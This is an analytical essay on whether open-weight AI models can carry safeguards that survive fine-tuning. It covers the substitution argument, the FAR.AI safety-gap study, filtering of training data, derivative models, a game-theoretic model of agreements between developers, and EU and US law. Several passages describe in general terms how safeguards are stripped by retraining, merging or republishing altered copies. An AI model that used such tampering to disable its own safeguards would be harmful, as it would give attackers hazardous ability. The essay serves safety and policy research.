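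Some developers doubt that restricting open models makes the world safer. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that concentrated control of very capable AI is the greater danger. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win bad cases, he argues, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that widely available models let many people find and repair flaws, and that defenders as a group have more computing power than attackers.

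His example is Hugging Face, which used an open model to deal with the July break-in. RedMonk identifies the model as one of Z.ai's GLM series and reports that leading closed models had refused to help. The incident is evidence against removing hacking skills from open models, though one case can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall.

The reasoning is weaker for biology, where defences take longer to build, and Zuckerberg treats this risk separately. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, and says developers should change course if harmful examples start to appear. Meanwhile, he wants governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. But a safeguard has to be in the weights before they are released, so if the first harmful example involves a model that people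 have already downloaded, its developer can only change later models.

Zuckerberg also says that American developers face many additional restrictions on training data, which gives foreign developers an advantage in open models. He wants American companies to have more freedom over the data they use, including the outputs of other models. He doesn't estimate the size of this burden. A biology filter needs little extra computation, but delaying a release to apply it could cost more. Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If the delay cost a tenth of R, the B required in the earlier example would rise from $7 million to $17 million.

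Meta has a financial interest in this argument because it can give models away and earn money from advertising, which the essay never mentions, as PPC Land pointed out. It also doesn't publish all its weights. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a free app can give people wide access to a closed model.

The essay is compatible with narrow protection, since Zuckerberg writes that developers should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them. If they refused to approve a dangerous model unless it had a durable safeguard, Meta would have to choose between releasing it with protection and keeping it closed.

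## What does one protected release accomplish alone?

A single protected release does little if attackers can download an equally capable unprotected model. It helps somewhat when the protected model is more capable than unprotected ones, or when attackers don't look for the most capable model. The best evidence on how people choose models for misuse comes from image generators, because no developer has yet released a leading language model with strong protection.

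### The substitution argument

Suppose researchers removed the safeguards from every open-weight model as far as they could, then tested each model for hazardous abilities. A determined attacker would choose the model with the highest score, so making any other model safer wouldn't reduce the hazard.

Let u be a new model's score if its developer releases it without protection, p its score with protection, and r the score of the best unprotected rival. Protection lowers the hazard on offer by

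max(u, r) − max(p, r).

If the new model's danger is 60 unprotected (u) and 20 protected (p), and the rival's is 55 (r), attackers can get 60 without the protection and 55 with it. Protection makes the new model 40 points less dangerous, but attackers lose only 5 points because they switch to the rival. The table uses the same values of u and p.

| Best unprotected rival | On offer if the new model is unprotected | On offer if it is protected | Reduction |
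|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 55 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Rivals keep improving, so a developer that starts in the second row moves to the third as soon as someone else releases an unprotected model that scores 60.

The value of p should be the score after attackers have tried to undo the protection. If they could retrain the model back up to 58, the protection would lower the hazard by 2 points instead of 5. The developer gains nothing on this measure by lowering p far below the rival's score, since a p of 50 has the same effect as a p of 20.

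The argument assumes that attackers know which model is most useful to them, can run it, and are willing to switch. It also assumes that one score captures everything they care about.

### How long a lead lasts

If a company publishes weights as capable as the best closed models, its lead should last about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. The blogger yaroslavvb put that lag at 2 to 3.5 months in mid-2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "only several months", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives less than a year. In the example, attackers would be limited to 55 instead of 60 for between two months and a year.

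A developer that leads only the other open models probably has less time. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper described a powerful new open model arriving every few weeks and topping the leaderboards until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's eleven-point lead in November 2026 may last longer than that. A lead can also disappear before release. Rivals caught up with gpt-oss in biology while OpenAI was still testing it.

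These figures measure general ability, and nobody has published a comparable lag for hazardous ability. Moonshot's hacking scores give a rough idea of how much difference a lead might make. Moonshot says that restricting the training data lowered its model's score from 90.5% to 81%. If no unprotected rival scored above 81%, the restriction lowered the highest available score by 9.5 points, but if the best rival scored 88%, it lowered it by only 2.5. In either case, fine-tuning might restore some of the lost skill.

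As with a staged release, a short delay helps more against hacking than against a biological attack, whose planner can wait for the next model. The benefit would last longer if rivals stopped publishing comparable weights.

### Why protection matters more in larger models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much of a model's apparent safety disappears when its safeguards are removed. They call this difference the safety gap. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

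The team estimated each model's dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers. One was the share of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons that the model answered correctly. The other was the share of openly dangerous requests that it agreed to answer. A model therefore scores low if it knows little or always refuses.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. The smallest Llama answered about 55% of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest about 85%, roughly 30 and 60 points above the 25% expected from guessing. If both complied with 95% of requests, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81.

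With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer that tested only these versions might conclude that its largest model was no more dangerous than its smallest. The safety gap grew with size in both families because safeguards blocked access to more knowledge in the larger models.

A durable safeguard should therefore prevent more harm in a large model than in a small one, and a large model is more likely to have the highest hazard score. This further supports protecting only the largest models, which would also leave most fine-tuners unaffected.

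Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, both with ordinary safety training and neither tamper-resistant. Their results therefore show how much a lasting safeguard could prevent, but not whether any existing one would last. Their measure is also a proxy, and it may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the knowledge test.

### Models that are easier to run, or handle images and sound

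Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users who don't alter models, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer. Each group can use a different set of models, so the best unprotected rival differs by group.

Suppose a new small model has a hazard score of 40 and runs on one chip. Unprotected rivals that also fit on one chip score 30, and much larger ones score 60. Protecting the small model leaves the highest available score at 60, but someone with a single chip is now limited to 30 instead of 40. The benefit shrinks if that person can rent more chips or find an online host that doesn't monitor customers closely.

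Handling images and sound could matter in a similar way. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment might be more useful to a novice than a text-only model with a slightly higher score. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with harmful prompts and similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. It reported results similar to those of other open models and concluded that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous abilities.

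No one has measured a case in which a language model was misused more because it was easier to run or could process images. Image generation offers some evidence that ease of use matters. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces how people used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from Stability AI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Early victims were mostly celebrities. Within months, new software made the model easier to customise, and private individuals became targets too.

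### Attackers who take whatever is popular

Stable Diffusion is also the closest thing to a natural experiment on protection. Stability AI trained the first versions, released from August 2022, on web images that included pornography. It filtered out adult content for version 2.0 in November 2022. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes that filter as rigorous and the one for version 2.1 as much more lenient. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023 without details of any filtering.

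Kamachee and colleagues counted sexually explicit images and models on Civitai, a model-sharing website. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their reported ratios of explicit to ordinary models.

| Version | Search hits for explicit images | Explicit fine-tuned models | Ordinary fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | About 900 |
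| SDXL | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Hardly anyone built on the filtered versions, whether for explicit images or for ordinary purposes. The ratio of explicit models to ordinary ones was less than half that of version 1.x, so the filter probably did discourage explicit use. But most of the collapse in the table happened because people disliked the model in general. Some users complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Stability AI had also changed the component that interprets prompts, so the filter wasn't the only difference.

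*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 handled openly sexual prompts better than version 1.5 but, despite the filter, still produced nude figures when a prompt mentioned certain artistic styles. People who wanted explicit images could also keep using version 1.x, which they had already downloaded. The counts therefore fit the substitution argument and don't show that the filter reduced the total number of abusive images.

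Filtering training data also carries a commercial risk. Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on explicit material after the backlash, which Kamachee and colleagues infer from how heavily SDXL is used for explicit content. A virology filter should meet less resistance, because far fewer customers want what it removes.

Data on video models suggests that people often use popular tools for misuse, but not always. Makers of explicit videos evidently also care whether a model suits their purpose. In a comparison by Kamachee and colleagues, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for about 91% of the ordinary videos and 94% of the explicit ones on Civitai. On the Reddit forums they searched, it accounted for 16% of the ordinary results and 40% of the explicit ones. Mochi 1, another open video model, made up nearly 14% of the ordinary model results on Civitai and a related archive but less than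 1% of the explicit ones.

Misuse of language models also seems to be concentrated. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face. A small number of model families accounted for a disproportionate share of later use, and three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. Many people may therefore take whatever a few publishers offer rather than search for the most capable model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use such models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious.

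If a popular developer protected its model, some casual misusers might not bother to find another. Kamachee and colleagues raise this possibility against the substitution argument as applied to deepfakes, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, so small obstacles can stop them. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the material.

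The comparison with piracy is imperfect, because a search engine that removes a link affects nearly all its users, whereas one developer controls only one of many models. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, determined users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

This exception is therefore plausible for common, low-effort abuse but weak for biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes casual misusers, who may give up if a hosting site removes a model, from motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Someone willing to work for months on a weapon can presumably take a few hours to compare models, though no one has measured how would-be weapon makers choose models.

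### Protection that derivative models inherit

People can build more than a thousand derivatives from one release. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that in January 2026, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model, had 608 fine-tuned versions, 173 adapters (add-on files that change how a model behaves), 14 merges with other models and 235 compressed versions. If DeepSeek had filtered hazardous biology out of the original, most of these 1,030 derivatives would probably lack it too, without any effort from their makers.

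The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their protection through fine-tuning on unrelated text, which is limited evidence that derivatives of a protected release would keep it too. But merging a filtered model with an unfiltered one might bring back the filtered-out knowledge, and fine-tuning on biology data might restore part of it. No one has followed a protected release through hundreds of public derivatives to see how many kept the protection.

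An attack can spread as easily as inherited protection. Once someone restores the missing knowledge and publishes the result, nobody else has to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download a version altered by a more skilled group instead of removing safeguards themselves. The protection therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, which is a demanding standard for filters that are easy to undo with the right data.

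A restored copy might still take a while to appear, because most people who publish altered models seem to want only fewer refusals. If someone did publish one, Hugging Face could remove it, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

Inherited protection can make the protected version the default for people who start from a popular model and never think about biology, but it doesn't lower the maximum hazard while a better unprotected model is available.

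### Showing that protection works at scale

A protected release might also persuade other developers to protect theirs. The model wouldn't need to be ahead of its rivals to do this, but it would have to be large enough for commercial developers to take the result seriously. Casper, who helped make the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, calls them a "proof of concept" and says that filtering well at scale is very hard.

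A larger release could settle some questions that tests on small models can't. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out alone. But it acknowledges that a very capable model might deduce what the developer removed. Tests on a large filtered model would show which view is closer to the truth.

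Research has already had some influence. Thinking Machines cites *Deep Ignorance* and the Anthropic filtering study among its reasons for pursuing the idea, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists choosing training data carefully as a way to make open models more tamper-resistant. But there is no documented case of one company protecting an open model because a rival's protected release had succeeded. Stability AI's retreat from its strict filter shows that a demonstration can also discourage a developer.

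A demonstration teaches others little unless the developer publishes what it removed and how well the protection withstood attack. Developers don't usually publish this information. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models and found that only two developers had said anything about filtering explicit material, both very briefly. They asked all ten for more information and received one short reply.

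### The dispute over marginal risk

The substitution argument suggests that if an equally dangerous model is available, protecting a new one achieves little and releasing it unprotected does little harm. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both used the second point to justify their releases. Thinking Machines noted that models at least as strong as Inkling in dangerous fields "are already downloadable" and that defenders already have to deal with them.

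Bengio and colleagues reported support for this reasoning in January 2025. They described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged against existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. Otherwise, a developer could be blamed for dangers that would exist without its model.

Critics object that small increases add up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can together raise risk substantially, even when each looks acceptable. Suppose the best open model has a hazard score of 55, and five developers in turn release models that each score 3 points higher than the last. Each developer could call 3 points immaterial, but after the fifth release the best open model scores 70.

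The developers' argument is sound when a new model is no more hazardous than an existing one that the same attackers can use, because even several such releases add no hazard. It is weaker when the new model is slightly more hazardous but tests can't reliably detect the difference. For example, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to be harmful beat DeepSeek R1 by only a few points on SecureBio's biology tests. With differences this small, it is hard to tell whether a release adds no hazard or is part of a steady increase.

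Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-model developer Z.ai, want developers to compare new models with existing ones, but they say most evaluations don't do so systematically. They also recommend that developers regularly check whether accumulated gains in capability warrant a stricter release standard. Thinking Machines likewise expects its assessment to change as its models approach the frontier.

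A protected release does not raise the baseline for the next developer. In the original example, an unprotected model scoring 60 becomes the new baseline, so a developer whose model scores 62 can say it adds only 2 points. If the first developer had protected its model, the baseline would still be 55 and the new model would add 7. A company that refuses to release any unprotected model adding more than 5 points would then have to protect the new model or keep it closed.

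Protection could thus prevent more harm than the initial 5-point reduction suggests, but only if the next developer applies such a limit honestly and no other company releases an unprotected model that scores 60 in the meantime. The safeguard also has to last, because a public copy with the missing knowledge restored would raise the baseline to that copy's score.

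## Could developers agree to protect their models voluntarily?

A developer that protects its models alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't, and an agreement among all developers would remove that risk. But such an agreement lasts only if every member gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, and one capable outsider can remove that gain. So far, companies and researchers have produced recommendations and research priorities, but no leading open-weight developer appears to have promised publicly that its models will resist fine-tuning.

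### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. Customers who account for 10 of that insist on unrestricted models, and the rest have no preference. Protecting a model costs 2.

If neither developer protects its model, each earns 50. If only one does, it gets half of the 90 from customers who don't mind protection, pays 2 for the protection and earns 43. Its rival gets the other 45 plus the 10 from customers who want an unrestricted model, so it earns 55. If both protect their models, those customers buy a protected one anyway because they have no alternative. The developers then split the full 100, pay 2 each and earn 48 each. In the table, A's income comes first.

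| | B does not protect | B protects |
|---|---|---|
| A does not protect | 50, 50 | 55, 43 |
| A protects | 43, 55 | 48, 48 |

A earns more without protection, whatever B does. If B leaves its model unprotected, A earns 50 without protection and 43 with it. If B protects its model, A earns 55 without protection and 48 with it. Either way, protection costs A 7, with 5 in lost customers and 2 in expenses. B is in the same position, so neither protects its model.

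Each developer gets 50 if neither protects its model and 48 if both do. An agreement to protect them therefore makes sense only if it brings the developers something besides sales.

Let G be a benefit that each developer receives only when both protect their models. G could come from fewer serious incidents or less pressure to ban open models. Özcan and colleagues fear that one major misuse could end openness altogether, so G might be large, but nobody has measured it.

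| G | Each earns if both protect | A earns if it breaks the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 55 | Neither wants an agreement |
| 5 | 53 | 55 | Both would gain from an agreement, but each gains more by breaking it |
| 10 | 58 | 55 | The agreement holds once both have joined |

Joint protection is stable once G exceeds 7, the difference between 55 and 48. Joint non-protection is also stable, because a developer that protects its model first still drops from 50 to 43 if the other doesn't follow. So each developer may wait for the other to go first, even if both are willing to protect their models.

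How confident A must be that B will protect its model depends on G. If B protects with probability q, protecting brings A an average gain of q × G and a certain loss of 7. With G at 10, A should protect only if it thinks B is more than 70% likely to do the same. With G at 20, that threshold falls to 35%. A credible public promise from B could therefore change A's decision.

Developers also face the same choice with every new release, which can sustain an agreement even when G is below 7. With G at 5, a developer that breaks the agreement earns 2 more once, then 3 less on each later release if its rival also stops protecting its models. The prospect of those losses deters cheating only if the rival can detect it.

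### One developer outside the agreement

A third developer could release an equally capable model without protection and sell it only to the customers who insist on an unprotected model. The two members would then split the remaining 90 and earn 43 each after costs. They would also lose G, because attackers could use the third model. A member that dropped its protection would save 2 and might win back half of the customers who left, which would bring its income to 50. The agreement would therefore collapse, however large G had been.

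This is the worst case. If the outsider's model is much less capable, or too large for most attackers to run, attackers lose something by switching to it and part of G remains. An agreement therefore needs only the developers whose open models would be about as useful to an attacker as the members' own.

Özcan and colleagues described the real market in similar terms in July 2025. One company could decide a model was too dangerous to publish, and another could publish a comparable one after minimal evaluation.

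### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 is a notable step towards a common standard, because a leading developer of open models helped write it. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and ordinary safety practices.
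- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit for a hazard such as biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

Tse and colleagues recommend placing a model in one of the framework's zones by weighing together where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope. The framework gives no single score for this. They want stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw copies of an open model. They accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, which would make it hard for rivals to tell a breach from an honest disagreement.

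The zones give developers a reason to invest in protection. A model belongs in the green zone only if its maliciously altered versions are acceptable too, so data filtering whose effects survived retraining could move a model from yellow to green, which ordinary refusal training could not do. Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they warn that researchers haven't established which training content produces which abilities. The alternatives they list are less mature. One is to train dangerous skills into a separate part of the model and withhold that part at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

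The framework offers recommendations, with no deadlines or penalties, and does not commit any developer, including Z.ai, to protecting its models. In terms of the game, it helps define what "protecting" a model would mean but does not change the developers' incomes.

Z.ai's own practice still falls far short of reliable protection. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in August and, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, took two extra weeks for safety testing. The security firm Irregular later found that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Anthropic, a competitor, reported that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 came out before the framework, so this isn't a breach of it, and Z.ai's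 next major release will be a better test of whether the company follows it.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The Singapore Consensus involves more companies but is even further from an agreement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The contributors included employees of Alibaba and Meta as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No contributor is listed as working for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral or Z.ai.

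The contributors want research on five things for open-weight models: testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, filtering training data, making unlearning durable, tracing harmful models to their origin, and preparing society for misuse that nobody prevents. They describe filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but say researchers don't yet know which abilities it works for.

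The most useful idea for an agreement is what Bengio and colleagues call an "area of mutual interest", meaning safety work that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but share safety information. Bengio and colleagues include shared filters that remove material such as bioweapon protocols from training data, because filters are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from training on that material.

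Developers probably don't benefit from training on the most dangerous documents, but a broad filter also removes ordinary virology, which is useful to a developer whose customers include vaccine companies.

The contributors call the document a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so the work of Alibaba and Meta employees on it does not commit their companies to anything. The conclusion is also rather pessimistic about voluntary action. The contributors write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

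### What the developers themselves have promised

None of the five best-known open-weight developers outside Z.ai appears to have made a public commitment that mentions resistance to fine-tuning.

Moonshot has come closest to voluntary protection in practice by cutting the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that doesn't commit it to doing the same for its next model. The analyst Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Kimi K3.1 Pro still came within a few points of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models for hacking, on a key benchmark.

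Meta announced Muse Spark Open without any such commitment, but its general safety record has improved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth among the companies it grades, up from sixth.

Mistral came last in the same index, and both it and DeepSeek failed. The grades cover safety in general, so they are weak evidence about tamper resistance, but a company that neglects ordinary safety work seems unlikely to volunteer for something harder. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. Mistral had also reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

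Nothing Alibaba or DeepSeek has said publicly appears to bind it to protect future models.

Thinking Machines is more candid than most developers in saying that nobody can treat refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights. It also says that "No lab builds this path alone" and plans to publish a more detailed release framework, including conditions for stopping. That makes it a plausible early member of an agreement, but it hasn't committed to a tamper-resistant release either.

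The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It is therefore no substitute for an agreement among developers.

### What would make an agreement easier

In the game, the developers all keep protecting their models if G exceeds 7, which is the cost of protection (2) plus half the demand from users who insist on unrestricted models (5). This formula can be used to compare ways of lowering the threshold.

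Sharing filters and test data reduces the cost. If it fell from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 7 to 5.5. Reducing the number of customers who object would help more. If the agreement covered only a narrow area of biology, and customers worth 2 instead of 10 objected, G would only have to exceed 1.5 at the lower cost. An agreement to filter out a few biological hazards looks much more realistic than one to remove hacking skills or block retraining in general, which would drive away many more customers.

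Developers would have to share filters carefully, because a well-organised collection of hazardous papers helps in building a filter but is also what an attacker needs to undo one. A trained classifier would be safer to share than the documents it was trained on, although it might also help someone find hazardous material.

The small number of leading developers also makes an agreement easier. Nine companies produced the main open models available in November 2026, and only some of those models were near the frontier. Tse and colleagues likewise limit their framework to open models near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. A handful of companies can negotiate with and monitor each other, which the thousands of people who publish derivatives cannot do.

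Developers would also need common tests, because a promise to "filter hazardous data" can mean almost anything. Moonshot could have kept such a promise with Kimi K3.1 Pro and still released a model with most of its hacking skill. It would be better to agree on a result, such as a limit on how much hazardous knowledge an independent laboratory can recover by retraining the model on a fixed budget. TamperBench shows that one team can test many models against the same attacks, but Tse and colleagues warn that existing test methods may make safeguards look more durable than they are.

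### Could hosting platforms enforce it?

Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart. Tse and colleagues write that these platforms are "where oversight actually happens". Once a developer has published a model's weights, the platforms and the companies that deploy the model are the main parties that can still check who is using it.

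A platform could label models that had passed a common test. The label would be useful only if it applied to one exact file, because an altered copy may no longer be protected. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one its developer published. A platform could tie the label to this signature, so that an altered copy would lose the label.

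A signature shows where a file came from but not whether its protection works. Altered versions of a model are also hard to trace. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Tools exist to infer which model an altered version came from, but a determined person can defeat them.

Labels would influence only customers who care about protection, and few seem to. A platform could have a larger effect by refusing to host powerful unprotected models. If a developer would lose more than 7 by being kept off the platform, protecting its model would be the better choice whatever its rival did, even if G were zero.

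But a platform that did this today would have to turn away nearly every leading open model, including the ones that attract most of its users. Platforms also compete with each other. If Hugging Face refused a model, the developer could publish it on ModelScope or its own website, and Hugging Face would lose visitors, so the platforms would need their own agreement. No major platform appears to require tamper resistance now.

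Even partial enforcement might stop casual misusers, though it would do less against determined ones.

### Newcomers and rival countries

The leading group changes quickly. Thinking Machines had no model of its own before July 2026, but by November its Inkling 2 Small ranked fifth among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. A newcomer can build on an unprotected model that is already public or train on its answers. Axios reported that Thinking Machines partly did this with Kimi K2.5.

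Newcomers also have the strongest reason to stay out of an agreement. They have less reputation to lose than established developers, and they can serve customers whom nobody in the agreement is serving.

Six of the nine leading developers are Chinese, two are American and one is French, so an agreement would have to survive hostility between their governments. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials accused the company of illegally training it on output from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak because of the timing of the two models. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the United States has since threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing has promised to retaliate.

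This affects G as well as goodwill. A Chinese developer might protect its models to reduce the pressure for a ban, but much of that pressure concerns copying and the models' country of origin. A biology filter would address neither, so G may be smaller for Moonshot than for Meta.

Governments may also dislike anything that makes their country's models less attractive. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve how people see the country. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that openness helps China compensate for its shortage of computing power. Still, a narrow filter for biological weapons would do little to reduce these benefits, and neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

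### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on what they will refuse to sell. In the game, joint protection works partly because customers who want an unrestricted model cannot get one elsewhere, and a competition authority could see that as companies conspiring to reduce choice. Sharing a filter or a test carries less legal risk than a joint promise not to release unprotected models, because each developer would still decide for itself what to release.

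American AI companies take the antitrust risk seriously enough to want an exemption for other kinds of cooperation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading developers are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. A commentary in Lawfare also supports laws that would let them fight copying together.

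The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return for the safe harbour, companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal aims to produce more American open models rather than protected ones, but lawmakers could add a test of resistance to retraining to the evaluation. An exemption in American law would not determine how Chinese or European authorities treated the same agreement.

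### Promises that are hard to check

Outsiders can download a model's weights but usually can't see its training data, and published documentation doesn't always reveal much about that data. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the training data document that Thinking Machines released with Inkling.

A developer could falsely claim to have filtered its data, saving the expense and keeping the customers it would have lost by filtering. Rivals who suspected this but couldn't prove it might then stop filtering too.

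Testing the finished model avoids part of the problem, because anyone can measure what it knows and how quickly it relearns what was removed. A poor result would show that the protection was weak, whatever the developer had done to the data. But testers can only try known attacks. And by the time rivals discover that a published model fails, people have already downloaded it, so members would have to let an independent laboratory test each model before release. They would then be trusting that laboratory with their most valuable product.

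In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues propose research on a more ambitious solution, in which features in AI chips could certify what a company had run on them without revealing its data or methods. Rivals in different countries could then check each other's promises. Engineers still have to make such features efficient and build them into existing computing centres.

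## Could governments require protection?

No law in force appears to require an open-weight model's safeguards to survive fine-tuning. The European Union comes closest with a voluntary code of practice, under which safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks but developers judge how well. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. China has begun registering exports of advanced AI technology while it considers restricting them.

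### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning that they could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including with attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model has systemic risk.

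The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that training the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. Their developers would therefore have the same duties as a French company training models at that scale.

The Act doesn't specify which safeguards a model needs, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers who sign it agree to use safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, given how they release the model. For a dangerous open-weight model, this commitment seems to rule out relying on refusals that a hobbyist can remove in an afternoon. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data.

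But the code doesn't set a minimum standard, such as an amount of retraining that a safeguard must withstand. A developer can also conclude that its model is safe enough without any durable safeguard, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. After release, signatories have to monitor for signs of serious risk, for example by watching software repositories and public forums, but they can't see what people do with private copies. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

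Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, so the threat of a fine matters more, because it can influence a developer before release.

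A fine could cost more than protection. In the earlier example, protection cost a developer $7 million in lost income and expenses. A company with $1 billion in turnover could face a fine of $30 million, so it would expect to save money by complying if it put the chance of that fine above 23%. But the Commission would first have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate, which is difficult without a minimum standard.

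The rules also hardly apply to people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. A developer could comply with a plan that included no tamper-resistant safeguard. The law also doesn't cover the main competition, Chinese models, because no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk.

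New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

California came closer to requiring durable protection in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before releasing a very large model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm. The developer would have remained responsible for a derivative, even one whose safeguards had been removed, unless someone had fine-tuned it on a very large scale at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might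 be just as dangerous.

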